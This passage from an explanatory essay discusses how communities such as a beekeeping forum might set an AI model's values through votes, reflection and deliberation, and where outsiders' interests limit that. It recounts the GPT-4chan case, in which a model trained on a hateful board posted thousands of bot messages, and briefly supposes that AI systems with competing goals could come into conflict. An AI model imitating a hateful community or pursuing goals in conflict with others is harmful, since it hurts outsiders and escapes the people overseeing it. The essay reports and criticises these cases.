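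Votes also don't have to be equal. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether expertise should earn extra weight. A retired bee inspector, for example, knows more about mites than someone who bought a first hive in April. Extra weight for the inspector seems reasonable on how to count mites, which has a right answer. It is harder to justify on whether to let weak colonies die, because the inspector's values have no special authority there. A forum that already elects its moderators can use the same electorate for the model. That electorate may be imperfect, but nobody chose it with the mite question in mind.

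### What members say and what they would endorse

People's first answers aren't always the ones they would stand by. A member may say "never treat" because friends do, without having read anything about how many untreated colonies die. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A forum could similarly train its model on the views that members would hold after reflection.

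This would correct some real mistakes, but nobody can observe views that people don't yet hold. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether people really have "true" values behind their stated ones, and warn that someone could use such corrections to remove inconvenient opinions. For example, a committee of keepers who treat would probably conclude that the others would also treat "on reflection".

Deliberation is one way to test this. The beekeepers could ask a random sample of members to rank the answers, give them the best case for each one, let them argue for a week and then ask them to rank the answers again. If 15 of the 35 who would never treat switched to counting first, instant runoff would choose counting first instead of never treating. The second ranking would be evidence of what these members think after reflection, because they gave it themselves. Members who took part would no longer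 be typical of those who hadn't, so the model should report both results when they differ.

Members' first answers may also be worth keeping. A congregation may value a commitment because its members keep it without reconsidering it every year. Asking them to justify it under time pressure could replace a settled value with whatever someone argued for most fluently that week.

### Communities whose values harm outsiders

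In 2022, the YouTuber and researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism and antisemitism. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, convincingly imitated the board's posts. Kilcher used it to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the board before he stopped them. The hosting site Hugging Face disabled downloads of the model, and hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning its deployment.

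GPT-4chan was a success by the standards in this field, because it learned from a real community's own words and probably represented that community better than any commercial chatbot would. But its harm fell largely on people outside the board. A survey of the board's users, or even a perfectly fair vote among them, wouldn't have helped because it would have left those people out.

*Modular Pluralism* acknowledges the same danger in its own design, since a hateful group could train a community model and add it to the system. Its developers say that users of the method should check that the community models aren't built for malicious purposes. Sorensen and colleagues likewise allow top-down restrictions on what counts as a reasonable answer or an acceptable perspective. Both proposals depend on some authority outside the community, but neither specifies who that should be.

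One argument for letting communities choose their model's values is that they know things outsiders don't. The former prisoners, for example, saw a danger in ordinary advice that the people who wrote it had missed. Outside control also tends to mean control by a few companies, whose models already reflect a narrow range of values. A general assistant isn't neutral either, because somebody chose its values too. Conitzer and colleagues compare the choice to that of a group that can't agree on a restaurant, where splitting up is sometimes better than making a minority eat somewhere it hates. Training costs so little that the beekeepers who refuse chemicals could make their own model and stop arguing about the forum's.

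Unlike diners who split up, communities with separate models can still affect each other. A beekeeper who never treats for mites can lose a colony to them, and the mites then spread to other people's hives. Separate models may divide people who would otherwise have kept talking, and Conitzer and colleagues add that AI systems with competing goals could come into conflict. Communities can also mistreat their own members. A teenager can't leave a strict congregation as easily as an adult can leave a beekeeping forum, and a model that answers her questions only in the congregation's terms removes one more source of other views.

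A community therefore has the strongest claim to decide a question when the consequences fall on people who chose to belong and can leave. The beekeepers can decide their model's tone, its customs and how much honey it advises keepers to take. Their claim is weaker on whether to treat mites, because neighbours bear part of the harm, so the model should at least tell newcomers about that harm and any legal duty to treat. They have no claim to a model that helps someone poison a neighbour's hives, even if many members want one.

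Such limits are hard to enforce. A hosting site can refuse to distribute a model, as Hugging Face did, and a company can refuse to run one, but neither can stop a group from training an open-weight model on its own computer.
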